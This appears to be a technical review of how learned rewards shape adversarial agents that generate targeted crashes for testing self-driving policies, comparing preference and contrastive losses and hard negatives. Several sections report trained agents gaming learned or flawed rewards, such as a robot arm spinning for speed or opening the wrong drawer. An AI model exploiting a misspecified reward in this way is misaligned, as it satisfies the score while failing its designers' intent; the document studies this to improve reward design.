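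That result depends on judges who sometimes make mistakes. If people choose the better of two trajectories 82% of the time, the 18% of mistakes show how much better it is. In AED's data the positive trajectory always wins, so the labels give the order but not the size of the gap. Doubling the returns in the example to 4.0 and 1.0 cuts the loss from 0.20 to 0.05, and once the model ranks every pair correctly, doubling the returns always lowers the loss. The size of the learned reward then depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large values. Christiano and colleagues used such a penalty and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

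The size of the gap matters because the adversary takes success rates into account, while the loss does not. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes more generally that designers fit a reward to compare trajectories but then use it to train an agent, a mismatch that can lead to suboptimal policies.

The two-crash example from the previous section illustrates the problem. The adversary can cause the intended left crash in 20% of runs and the right crash in 90%. Suppose it trains on the learned reward alone, which gives the left crash 2.0 and the right crash 0.5. Its choice then depends on what the model gives a run with no crash at all:

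| Return for no crash | Average when trying for the left crash | Average when trying for the right crash | Better strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | −0.40 | 0.35 | Right |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Right |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Left |

The loss on the pair is 0.20 in every row. Qiu and colleagues don't mention runs without a crash among the negatives. Adding such runs would train the model to rank them below a left crash, but it would not determine how the model ranks a right crash against no crash, because no pair would compare the two.

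### Why longer runs can score higher

The model adds up its reward over every step, so a run can earn a high return just by lasting a long time. Suppose the left-lane-change crashes take 40 steps, because the adversary has to wait for the tested car to pull out, while cut-ins take 15. A model that gives a reward of 0.1 per step, whatever the cars are doing, produces returns of 4.0 and 1.5. The predicted probability that the left-lane-change crash is preferred is then 0.92, and the loss is 0.08. This is a lower loss than in the worked example, although the model has learned nothing about driving. An adversary trained on this reward would keep the run going for as long as possible and might never crash. If the unwanted crashes were the longer ones, the model could instead give a negative reward at each step, and the adversary would learn to end the run quickly with whatever crash came first.

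Using clips of equal length removes this shortcut but leaves another problem. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that a constant added to the reward at every step cancels out when two clips are equally long. The comparisons can't reveal the constant, but it can change the best policy if the agent's choices affect how long a run lasts. In their example, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so it hurries. If the constant turns −1 into +1, the comparisons stay the same, but the agent now does best by never reaching the goal. This problem made learning from comparisons fail badly in their own experiments with small grid worlds until they added a correction.

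*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes one correction, which treats a finished run as continuing forever with a reward of 0 at each step. A clip that extends past the end of a run then has fewer steps on which the constant counts, so the comparisons can reveal it. Christiano and colleagues avoided runs of varying length altogether, though their reason was that the moment a run ends can give away what the task is. Neither measure would stop a model from using length as a cue if whole runs with the wanted crash really do last longer. To prevent that, a tester could pair runs of similar length.

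Discounting can also reverse the order of two crashes, because AED's formula for comparing trajectories has no discount, whereas its adversaries maximise a discounted return. Suppose the model gives 2.0 for a left crash at step 40 and 1.5 for a right crash at step 10. It ranks them correctly, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the left crash is worth 1.34 at the start of the run and the right crash is worth 1.36.

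Qiu and colleagues don't say whether they compared whole runs or clips, or whether they controlled for length, so it is unclear how much any of this affected their results.

### Putting the two rewards together

The paper explains in two sentences how it combines the learned reward with the original one. Training uses both and penalises the adversaries if the learned reward identifies a trajectory as another type. This could describe several rules that can have very different effects.

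Suppose the original reward gives 100 for a left-lane-change crash but, because of a flaw in its code, also gives 100 for a right-lane-change crash. The learned returns are again 2.0 for the left crash and 0.5 for the right. If the adversary succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a left crash and 90% of its attempts at a right crash, and earns nothing for a run without a crash, it goes left only if the right crash earns less than 0.22 times as much as the left one.

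| Rule | Left crash | Right crash | Right as a share of left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward alone | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Add the learned reward | 102 | 100.5 | 0.99 |
| Add 100 times the learned reward | 300 | 150 | 0.50 |
| Subtract 100 if the learned return is below 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last rule changes what the adversary does, and it needs a threshold that the loss does not determine. Returns of 12.0 and 10.5 would have fit the data equally well, but both crashes would then exceed the threshold of 1 and the penalty would never apply. Someone has to set the threshold by looking at the scores of labelled crashes.

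The paper also doesn't give the weight of the learned reward, the size of the penalty, the number of crashes and pairs, or the proportion of each type of negative. It is unclear whether Qiu and colleagues train the adversaries from scratch with the combined reward or continue training the existing ones, and whether they update the learned reward as the adversaries change.

Updating the learned reward with new comparisons during training can matter. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played the same rally over and over. An adversary that has learned to avoid the unwanted crashes in the data might similarly find new kinds of unwanted crashes.

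*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* spells out a complete rule for a similar problem. The method leaves the original reward in place and learns a correction, g, which it adds at every step. Its loss has three parts:

- the Bradley-Terry loss for the original reward plus g
- a penalty on g for both trajectories in any pair that the original reward already ranked correctly
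- a penalty on g for the preferred trajectory in any pair that the original reward ranked wrongly

The third part steers the correction towards lowering the worse trajectory's return instead of raising the better one's. In the example above, the tester could keep the adversary on the left either by raising the return of the left crash above 450 or by lowering the return of the right crash below 22. The Bradley-Terry loss alone does not favor either change, and it almost vanishes once the two returns are about five points apart, which is far too small a gap to change the adversary's choice.

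The researchers tested the method on four tasks with known reward hacks, including the highway-merging task that Pan and colleagues used, with simulated rather than human preferences. It matched or beat every alternative. When they went back to the plain Bradley-Terry loss, training became less stable and the agents earned less true reward on all four tasks. None of the tasks involved testing another system, but the results suggest that AED's missing details could matter.

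### What the preference stage added

Qiu and colleagues tested AED in one simulator with two road layouts, a highway and a roundabout. The policies under test were value iteration (VI), robust value iteration (RVI) and the D3QN network. Each policy faced either two or three adversaries. The combinations of layout, policy, number of adversaries and three failure types give 36 settings. They repeated each 10-million-step training run with three random seeds.

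An ablation compares AED with Parallel Eureka, which is AED without the preference stage. The table gives the percentage of simulation runs that ended in an effective failure of the intended type, first for Parallel Eureka and then for AED. The number in each column heading is the number of adversaries.

| Setting | VI, 2 | RVI, 2 | D3QN, 2 | VI, 3 | RVI, 3 | D3QN, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
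| Highway, left | 97.22 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 73.89 → 90.00 | 97.22 → 100 | 97.78 → 100 | 32.22 → 88.89 |
| Highway, right | 90.00 → 95.00 | 83.89 → 87.77 | 90.56 → 100 | 92.78 → 90.00 | 75.56 → 90.56 | 11.11 → 12.22 |
| Highway, rear-end | 53.33 → 60.56 | 58.33 → 63.89 | 13.89 → 31.11 | 90.56 → 95.60 | 47.22 → 82.22 | 36.11 → 55.00 |
| Roundabout, left | 7.22 → 6.67 | 5.00 → 8.33 | 8.89 → 8.89 | 1.11 → 3.33 | 1.11 → 4.44 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
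| Roundabout, right | 12.78 → 10.56 | 8.33 → 10.56 | 2.22 → 3.89 | 17.22 → 24.44 | 11.11 → 16.11 | 5.00 → 8.33 |
| Roundabout, rear-end | 3.33 → 6.67 | 2.78 → 3.33 | 15.56 → 21.67 | 5.56 → 17.78 | 7.78 → 11.67 | 5.56 → 5.00 |

The rate rose in 29 settings, stayed the same in three and fell in four. The largest gain by far, from 32.22% to 88.89%, was in the left-lane-change case described earlier, with D3QN and three highway adversaries. The median gain was much smaller, about 5 percentage points on the highway and 3 on the roundabout, although several highway rates were already close to 100%.

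With the same policy and the same three adversaries, rear-end crashes rose from 36.11% to 55.00%, but right-lane-change crashes rose only from 11.11% to 12.22%. D3QN is vulnerable to right-lane-change crashes, because two adversaries caused them in every run after the preference stage. The third adversary may take up the space that the tested car needs to move right, or the training may have failed for some other reason.

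On the roundabout, AED's best rate was 24.44%. In 14 of the 18 roundabout settings, the language-model reward alone had succeeded in less than 10% of runs, and the preference stage raised none of these above 18%. This would be expected if the method needs examples of the intended crash to learn from. The rate for left-lane-change crashes with D3QN and three adversaries stayed at zero, and there may have been no such examples in that setting.

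Some of the low roundabout rates could also mean that the tested policies had few weaknesses. That can't be the whole explanation, because VDARS did better than AED in four roundabout settings. In the clearest case, with two adversaries facing robust value iteration, VDARS caused rear-end crashes in 13.90% of runs and AED in 3.33%. On the highway, AED did better than VDARS in all 18 settings.

### How strong the evidence is

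Many of the individual changes are too small to mean much. Nearly all the rates in the table are multiples of 1/180, as they would be if each came from 180 test runs, 60 per seed. If so, right-lane-change crashes rose from 20 (11.11%) to 22 (12.22%), two of the four falls are one crash each, and the change is five crashes or fewer in 15 of the 36 settings. The overall pattern of 29 rises and four falls is much harder to attribute to chance.

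Three seeds is also a small sample when training can fail completely on one of them. An average of 32.22% could mean that each seed succeeded about a third of the time, or that one succeeded almost always and the other two never did. The number in brackets beside each rate in the published table might help, but the paper doesn't explain it. It can't be the standard deviation of the three rates written as a fraction, because the number beside 11.11% is 0.64, and three rates with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 0.19.

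If AED's adversaries continued training with the combined reward, they trained for more steps than Parallel Eureka's, and some of the gain could come from the extra training. Giving Parallel Eureka's adversaries the same additional steps would show whether it does.

A harder problem is that the table counts successes per run and does not show what happened in the other runs. In 11 of the 18 highway settings, AED's rate is above 88%, so unwanted crashes can occur in less than 12% of runs. But when the adversaries cause right-lane-change crashes in only 12.22% of runs, the rest could end in left-lane-change crashes, cut-ins or no crash. A table of intended and actual crash types, like the invented one in the first section, would show how often each reward still leads to other types of crash.

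The ablation also removes the whole preference stage, so it can't separate the stage's two intended effects, filtering out ineffective accidents and telling one failure type from another. In the one case with a breakdown, nearly all the unwanted crashes were ineffective accidents, so almost all of the gain must have come from the filtering. This is good evidence that examples can improve on a coded rule about blame, but hardly any evidence that they can stop a reward for left lane changes from also rewarding right lane changes, the paper's own example of the problem. To test that, Qiu and colleagues could start from a reward that does confuse left and right, then train one model with only ineffective accidents as negatives and another with only the other types.

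Finally, similar criteria seem to shape the original reward, determine which crashes count as positives, and determine which crashes count as successes in the results. Suppose that under these criteria a crash is the tested car's fault whenever an adversary was already in the next lane, even if the adversary then sped up to close the gap. The original reward would be high for these crashes, the learned reward would be trained on them as positives, and the final score would include them as effective failures. The success rate could rise to 100% while the crashes became less useful to an engineer. A person did watch videos when choosing among the six original rewards, but the paper doesn't report a similar check on the final crashes. An easy test would be to ask people who had not seen the criteria to judge a random sample of them.

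### Later work

Nobody seems to have published a replication of AED. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes how AED generates rewards and trains adversaries. Other groups have since used preference learning to create dangerous traffic, but with different aims.

The closest in method is ADV-0, from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), which also labels its pairs automatically. A model of ordinary traffic proposes several paths for an adversarial car. ADV-0 uses the driving policy's recent driving in the same scene to quickly estimate the return it would earn against each path, and labels the path with the lower return as preferred. The pairs train the traffic model directly, without a separate reward model, and a penalty keeps its paths close to normal traffic. The driving policy trains too,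 so ADV-0 relabels the pairs as the policy's weaknesses change.

ADV-0 does not try to separate failure types, and it treats a narrow target as a drawback. It argues that an adversary that looks only for collisions will miss other failures, such as leaving the road, and that a policy trained against that adversary can learn to avoid particular collisions while staying vulnerable to everything else. Under its labels, a left-lane-change crash and a right-lane-change crash are equally good if they reduce the policy's return by the same amount.

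*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) lets the tester set how adversarial the traffic is, but not which kind of crash it causes. Driving policies trained across a range of these settings completed more of their routes than policies trained on other generators' scenarios, including in tests built from those generators' traffic.

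## Choosing the counter-examples: classifiers and contrastive losses

A learned reward separates the intended crashes from the negatives in its training data. How it treats any other crash depends on what the model learned from those examples. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) makes the same point about image recognition. A car detector and an airplane detector can use the same loss, and their training images determine which object each one detects.

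The table below uses the earlier highway scene with four possible crashes. Each row gives a rule that would perfectly separate left-lane-change crashes from one set of negatives.

| Negatives | A rule that is enough | Unwanted crashes that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | The cars collided | Right lane change, rear-end, cut-in |
| Cut-ins | No adversary cut in | Right lane change, rear-end |
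| Cut-ins and rear-end crashes | The tested car was changing lanes | Right lane change |
| All three unwanted crashes | The tested car was moving left | None |

A model might learn a narrower rule than it needs, but the loss does not favor one. Eysenbach and colleagues describe several earlier methods that train a classifier to distinguish successful outcomes from random states. For a tester, this approach would correspond to the first row and produce a reward for any collision.

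A right-lane-change crash is a *hard negative* here, meaning a counter-example that closely resembles the intended type. Ordinary driving is an easy one.

### Three losses applied to the same crashes

The simplest option is a binary classifier. A model gives each trajectory a score f(τ), which a formula turns into the probability C(τ) that the trajectory is a left-lane-change crash:

C(τ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(τ)))

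loss = −Σ ln C(τ⁺) − Σ ln(1 − C(τ⁻))

The first sum runs over the positives, τ⁺, and the second over the negatives, τ⁻. After training, the adversary's reward is the log-probability, ln C(τ).

A *contrastive* loss compares trajectories with one another instead of judging each one separately. The best-known version, InfoNCE, which van den Oord and two co-authors proposed in 2018, sets one positive against K negatives:

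loss = −ln [exp f(τ⁺) / (exp f(τ⁺) + Σ exp f(τ⁻))]

With a single negative, this is the Bradley-Terry loss that AED uses. The score f itself serves as the reward.

The last option is a single model that sorts trajectories into all the failure types at once. It gives each trajectory one score per type, f_k, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(k | τ) = exp f_k(τ) / Σ exp f_j(τ)

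loss = −Σ ln P(true type | τ)

reward for type k = ln P(k | τ) − ln p(k)

Here p(k) is how common type k is, so the reward is positive when the model rates type k as more likely than p(k). *Diversity Is All You Need* (Eysenbach et al., 2018) used a reward of this form, but without named types. The agent received a random number at the start of each run, and a second network, the discriminator, tried to guess the number from what the agent did. The agent got more reward when the number was easy to guess, so it learned a recognisably different behaviour for each number. Two of those behaviours could be left-lane-change crashes at different speeds. Qiu and colleagues criticise general measures of diversity because the differences they produce may not match the categories people use. Replacing the random numbers with labelled failure types avoids this problem.

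To compare the three, suppose a partly trained model gives "left" scores of 2.0 to a left-lane-change crash, 1.5 to a right-lane-change crash and −1.0 to a cut-in. The softmax model also uses scores for the other types, "right" and "ineffective", which are 1.0 and 0 for the left crash, 2.0 and 0 for the right crash, and −1.0 and 2.0 for the cut-in. The three types are equally common.

As before, the adversary can cause the left crash in 20% of runs and the right crash in 90%. It receives the reward once, at the end of each run. A run without a crash earns 0 under InfoNCE and the softmax, and −4.61 under the classifier, which is the natural logarithm of a 1% probability.

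| Reward | Left crash | Right crash | Cut-in | Average when trying for left | Average when trying for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, ln C | −0.13 | −0.20 | −1.31 | −3.71 | −0.64 |
| InfoNCE, f | 2.00 | 1.50 | −1.00 | 0.40 | 1.35 |
| Softmax, ln P + ln 3 | 0.69 | 0.04 | −2.00 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

All three rewards rank the crashes correctly, but only the softmax makes the left crash the better target, because the right crash has its own type and scores higher on that type than on "left". The advantage comes from the extra labels, and a classifier trained on enough right-lane-change crashes could match it.

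The left crash becomes the better target only if the classifier gives the right crash a probability below about 3%, which would take a lot of training. The threshold is this low because a log-probability falls steeply near zero, so runs without a crash reduce the adversary's reward far more than a crash of the wrong type does.

A threshold makes this easier. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026), a system for training robots to assemble electronics, gives the robot a reward of 1 when the classifier's probability exceeds 0.85, and 0 otherwise. In the example, the probabilities are 0.88 for the left crash and 0.82 for the right one, so only the left crash would earn a reward with that threshold. But the right crash is only 0.03 below the threshold, and at 0.86 it would earn the full reward.

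A weakness of the softmax is that every trajectory must belong to exactly one of the listed types. If a car changes lanes to the left and hits a slower car from behind, "left lane change" and "rear-end" might each get a probability of one half, although the crash is a clear example of both. Runs without a crash also need their own type.

### When nearly all the negatives are alike

The AED paper doesn't report its mix of negatives, so suppose a tester trained the left-lane-change model only on the 300 crashes inferred earlier from the paper's case study. The 110 left-lane-change crashes would be the positives. Of the 190 negatives, 187 (98.4%) would be ineffective accidents and three would be rear-end collisions.

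A model could do very well on these data by recognising only ineffective accidents. For example, it might rank a left crash above an ineffective accident with a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01 per pair, but give rear-end crashes the same scores as left crashes, for a loss of 0.69 per pair. Its average loss would be just 0.02 because only 330 of the 20,900 pairs include a rear-end crash. A model that guesses on every pair would have an average loss of 0.69.

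Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured this effect in robots. They used Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores videos of robots on how well the robot followed an instruction. The instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They were most interested in failures where the robot opened the upper drawer instead.

They report accuracy as the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The overall figure is a weighted average:

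A = λ A_neighbour + (1 − λ) A_other

λ is the neighbouring failure's share of all failures. The robot's starting policy produced 72 wrong-drawer failures and 352 others, most of which made little progress on the task, so λ was 0.17. Robometer separated successes from the other failures well (0.914) but barely separated them from wrong-drawer failures (0.539). The overall figure was still a respectable 0.850. In the illustration from AED, λ is only 0.016, so a model that could not distinguish rear-end crashes from left-lane-change crashes at all could still reach 0.99.

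Luo and colleagues then trained the robot on Robometer's scores. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, and its rate of wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. When they instead used the simulator's record of the drawer's position as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a physical robot, training on Robometer nearly tripled wrong-drawer failures, from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

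Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures a slightly lower average score (0.61) than successes (0.64), but the average over all runs was 0.32. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises departures from the starting policy:

new frequency of τ ∝ old frequency of τ × exp(r(τ) / β)

When β is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average. Opening the wrong drawer became more common because it scored higher than doing almost nothing, even though it never scored higher than success.

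This suggests a check that testers could adapt. Luo and colleagues run the starting policy, label its outcomes, and compare the neighbouring failure's average reward with that of the runs it could replace. This comparison correctly predicted the effect of training in all nine of their studies, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training. In a block-stacking task, the check flagged one of three arrangements, and training on Robometer's scores raised wrong-block stacks there from 20% to 69%. Such stacks disappeared in the other two arrangements. For a driving adversary, testers could score a few hundred of its early runs and see whether right-lane-change crashes score above the average run.

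### Balancing types and weighting hard negatives

The simplest remedy is to give each type of negative the same total weight. In the illustration, each rear-end crash would count 62 times as much as each ineffective accident, and the model that recognised only ineffective accidents would have an average loss of 0.35 instead of 0.02. It could lower that loss only by learning some difference between rear-end and left-lane-change crashes.

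With only three examples, however, the model might learn the wrong difference between crash types. If all three rear-end crashes happened at high speed, it could learn that left-lane-change crashes are slow. One wrong label would also mislabel a third of the examples of that type. Weighting can't help with right-lane-change crashes, because the case study has none.

More examples are a better remedy, and AED's adversaries for the other types produce them. In the invented table of intended and obtained types, ineffective accidents make up only 120 (53%) of the left-lane-change model's 225 negatives. If AED's real data are similar, the imbalance is much milder than its case study suggests.

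In simulated driving, another way to get a hard negative is to mirror a recorded left-lane-change crash from left to right. This produces a right-lane-change crash that is identical in every other respect. The negative is about as hard as possible, because the model cannot use speed, timing or distance to separate the pair.

Instead of balancing types, testers can give more weight to the negatives the model currently scores highest. InfoNCE does this automatically, because training lowers each negative's score in proportion to its share of the sum in the loss. In the three-crash example, that share is 0.37 for the right crash and 0.03 for the cut-in, a ratio of 12 to 1. The binary classifier also lowers the right crash's score more, but the ratio is only 3 to 1.

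This works only if the rare type is among the negatives in the comparison. If a tester draws negatives at random from the case-study mix, each has a 1.6% chance of being a rear-end crash. The chance of drawing at least one is 21% with 15 negatives and 63% with 63 negatives. If one of the 63 is a rear-end crash that scores the same as the positive, and the other 62 score five points lower, the rear-end crash gets more than twice as much pressure as the rest combined.

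Large batches help for this reason. In *Stabilizing Contrastive RL*, Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) note that the number of negative pairs grows with the square of the batch size, and they recommend batches of 2,048 for training robots to reach a goal shown in a picture. Their negatives are random states, though, so most are presumably easy.

Weighting hard negatives also magnifies labelling mistakes. Suppose someone labels a left-lane-change crash ineffective, although the tested car had plenty of time to avoid it. The model will correctly give it a high score, so the loss will give it the most weight among the negatives and push its score down. Crashes where blame is debatable are the most likely to be mislabelled this way.

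Some researchers deliberately do the reverse. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success and Failure*, train AI agents to operate computer programs. They start from a loss called REAL, which handles many successes and failures together:

loss = ln(1 + Σ exp(−s⁺/λ)) + ln(1 + Σ exp(s⁻/λ))

Here s measures how much training has raised the probability of a run, and λ is a temperature that sets how sharply the loss responds to s. The loss already puts the most pressure on the failures with the highest s. Gu and colleagues reduce the pressure on failures that matched a successful run for longer before going wrong, because most of what the agent did in those runs was right. That makes sense for an agent that is learning to finish a task. But an adversary that nearly causes a left-lane-change crash and then causes a right-lane-change crash has produced exactly the result the tester wants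 to discourage.

### What hard negatives have achieved in robotics

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) give the clearest measurement of what extra negatives do. They wanted a model that could watch a robot and rate its progress from 1 to 5, but most public robot videos show only successes, so they made negatives from those videos in two ways. The first was to keep the video and change the instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. The second was to cut the video off before the robot had finished.

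With both kinds of negatives, the smaller of their two models was off by an average of 0.845 points. Without the shortened videos the error rose to 1.075, and without either kind it rose to 1.450. However, the test set contained negatives made in the same two ways. On a separate group of videos in which robots had failed naturally, the added negatives made no real difference (the error was 0.806 with them and 0.797 without). The training data already included natural failures from the same source.

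Luo and colleagues tested the larger RoboReward model on the drawer task. It gave the same average score, 0.95, to robots that opened the middle drawer and robots that opened the upper one. Training with it as the reward raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points and successes by only 5.9. The model had been trained on tens of thousands of made-up negatives but still did not distinguish one drawer from another in this scene. Luo and colleagues recommend adding negatives in which the robot performs the same action on a different object.

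They also had some success with a much smaller classifier trained on the task itself. It learned from 384 labelled runs, 91 of them successes. Three-quarters of the runs came from policies that had already trained on various rewards, so the failures probably included some that training tends to produce. Luo and colleagues used its estimated probability of success as the reward, starting from a different drawer-opening policy:

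| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures | AUROC, success against wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 points | +3.8 points | 0.372 |
| Small classifier | +15.8 points | −1.2 points | 0.862 |

This result is encouraging for testers, who can label a few hundred crashes. But it does not isolate the effect of hard negatives, because the small classifier also had labels from the simulator and only one task to learn.

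The training images for PAKT's classifiers include hard negatives. Johannsmeier and Narang trained one classifier for each of four assembly tasks, using about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative camera images per task. An operator steered the robot through short attempts and held down a button whenever the part was correctly in place. Images recorded while the button was down became positives, and the rest became negatives. The operator deliberately included near misses, such as a part that was only partly inserted or sat crookedly. For installing a memory module, the near misses included touching the wrong slot, which is much like changing lanes in the wrong direction.

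Johannsmeier and Narang state that these images reduce false positives, but they did not train a classifier without them for comparison. Their robots succeeded in 98% to 100% of final trials. They mainly compare ways of controlling and teaching the robot, and they used the same procedure to train classifiers throughout, so the improvements they report don't measure the effect of the negatives.

### Preference learning for realistic or difficult traffic

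Two driving systems from the previous section also choose their counter-examples carefully, but neither targets a type of crash. Like ADV-0, SAGE, the system in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, starts from paths that a traffic model proposes for an adversarial car. It ranks every feasible path, meaning one that obeys the map (for example, by staying on the road), above every infeasible one. It then ranks the feasible paths by how dangerous and how realistic they are, ignoring pairs that are nearly tied.

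Like ADV-0, SAGE trains the traffic model directly on these pairs:

loss = −ln σ(β [ln(π(τ_w) / π_ref(τ_w)) − ln(π(τ_l) / π_ref(τ_l))])

τ_w is the better path and τ_l the worse one. The traffic model in training is π, π_ref is a frozen copy of the original, and σ is the function that turned the classifier's score into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the score measuring how much more likely training has made a path. If training doubles the probability of the better path and halves that of the worse one, the loss with β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.22.

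At its most aggressive setting, SAGE caused a collision in 76% of runs against a car that repeated a recorded drive. An earlier generator, CAT, caused collisions in 95%, but its penalty for crossing road lines was more than eight times as high. Against a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, the collision rates were 28% for SAGE and 30% for CAT. With the strict ranking, nearly 90% of SAGE's paths stayed feasible during training. The share was lower with a weighted penalty for infeasible paths, and it fell sharply with no map rule at all.

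Ranking crashes in tiers too could backfire for a narrow reward. If the intended type came first, other effective failures second and ineffective accidents last, the middle tier would give partial credit to neighbouring types. In the two-crash example, anything above 22% of the full reward was enough to draw the adversary away from the intended crash. AED avoids the problem by putting all its negatives in a single group.

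ADV-0, from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, targets anything that lowers the driving policy's return, including making the tested car stall at a junction. Its quick estimates of return rank pairs of paths correctly 80% of the time. It discards pairs with similar estimated returns and pairs whose paths lie close together to limit the effect of ranking mistakes.

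ADV-0 discards paths that are close together, which is reasonable for its purpose but removes many of the hard negatives. Two paths that differ by a metre or two can lead to different crashes, and a reward meant to separate those crashes would learn most from such pairs.

ADV-0 made policies trained by reinforcement learning crash in 41% of runs, compared with 37% for CAT and 35% for SAGE. Policies trained against ADV-0 crashed in 24% of tests on average, while those trained only on recorded traffic crashed in 32%. These figures count all types of collision together.

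### Driving studies that target a type of crash

No published driving study seems to use a contrastive loss with many negatives to separate failure types, although a recent or little-known one may exist. AED comes closest, but it uses one negative at a time.

Other researchers have targeted particular types of crash by making the type an input to the traffic generator. *KG-ASG* uses a knowledge base of collision modes organised like the US pre-crash typology described earlier. Each entry lists the cars' relative positions, typical triggers such as hard braking or a late merge, and how to steer the adversary towards the crash. A model learns to match traffic scenes to these entries.

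*Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) lets the tester specify one of five collision types and the time until impact. Its scenarios produced more collisions than those of other controllable generators for all five types, and matched the requested crashes more closely. One of those generators, C-STRIVE, often failed to produce a rear-end scenario in which a car overtakes and then brakes sharply. The car drove on normally instead. The paper's explanation is that C-STRIVE lacks detailed guidance about collision types, so it reproduces the safer behaviour that dominates its training data.

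## How a learned reward can be misspecified in its turn

A reward learned from examples can be wrong in ways that don't show up in its training data. It may depend on a feature that happens to accompany the intended crash in those data. Or it may rank every crash in the data correctly but misjudge crashes that the adversary discovers later. Testing the reward on held-out crashes often misses both problems, because those crashes usually come from the same source as the training set.

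### When every left-lane-change example is fast

Suppose all the left-lane-change crashes in the data happened at 30 metres per second and all the unwanted crashes at 20. This isn't far-fetched, because a car usually pulls out to overtake when it is travelling faster than the traffic ahead. Now take a very simple reward model:

score = a × L + b × v

L is 1 if the tested car was moving left and 0 otherwise, v is its speed, and training sets a and b. The table compares a model that uses only direction (a = 2, b = 0) with one that uses only speed (a = 0, b = 0.2).

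| Crash | Direction model | Speed model |
|---|---|---|
| Left lane change at 30 m/s (in the data) | 2 | 6 |
| Unwanted crash at 20 m/s (in the data) | 0 | 4 |
| Left lane change at 20 m/s (new) | 2 | 4 |
| Right lane change at 35 m/s (new) | 0 | 7 |

Both models score the intended crash two points higher than the unwanted one, so both have a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.13, and nothing in the data favors the first over the second. But an adversary trained on the speed model gets the most reward from fast crashes of any type, and it could cause them by clearing the road so that the tested car accelerates.

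Mirroring the left-lane-change crashes, as the previous section described, would expose the speed model, but rear-end crashes and cut-ins have no such convenient copies.

### Accurate reward models that trained bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem experimentally in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots whose true reward they knew. They generated runs by mixing varying amounts of random actions into an expert policy, then used the true reward to label the better run in each of 52,326 pairs. They fitted a reward model to these pairs, trained a new policy on it, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward.

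| Task | Model's accuracy on new pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did (45.0 against 3.4 for reaching). The poor behavior therefore came from the learned reward itself, not from a failure to optimize it.

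The reaching arm folded up and spun. In the training data, high speed was weakly correlated with high reward, and spinning produced far more speed than any example had. The feeding robot moved its spoon behind the person's head. Nearly all the example runs approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a smaller *signed* distance along one axis, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The coded lane-change reward had the opposite error, because its use of `abs` removed a sign that mattered.

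Tien and colleagues then tried removing distractors, inputs that had no effect on the true reward. In the reaching task, these were joint angles and velocities. Removing them greatly improved the resulting policy, and the more of them remained, the worse it did. In the feeding task, removing distractors didn't help much, because the misleading feature was the distance to the mouth, which the model needed.

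Noisy preferences also did damage that was not visible in the accuracy figures. One simulated labeller mislabelled only about 3% of pairs, mostly those in which the two runs were close in quality. The model trained on those labels was at least as accurate on new pairs as one trained on perfect labels, but it produced a far worse policy.

Hiding information had the largest effect. In a version of the feeding task where the reward model could observe the food, the robot succeeded in 97.3% of runs. Without that information, it succeeded in 4.0%, because it spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy with the same restricted view but the true reward still succeeded in 99.0%. AED could have a similar weakness, since its learned reward depends on what the adversary observes and does. If a person judges fault from something in the video that the adversary cannot observe, the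 reward model has to rely on whatever correlates with it in the adversary's observations and actions.

Performance on the itch-scratching task did not improve with more data, a larger model or perfect labels. It improved sharply only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully. A tester could similarly give the model a direct input for "the tested car was moving left" instead of requiring it to infer this from positions.

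These failures don't always occur. In another task, making a simulated cheetah run, the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, and with enough data the model learned roughly the right reward. A reward for "left lane change, and the tested car's fault" is closer in complexity to the reward for scratching an itch.

### Choosing comparisons that expose the wrong feature

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds with misleading features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Good runs go straight to the goal and stop there, so a reward model can easily learn to reward still water, which the agent can produce by stopping anywhere.

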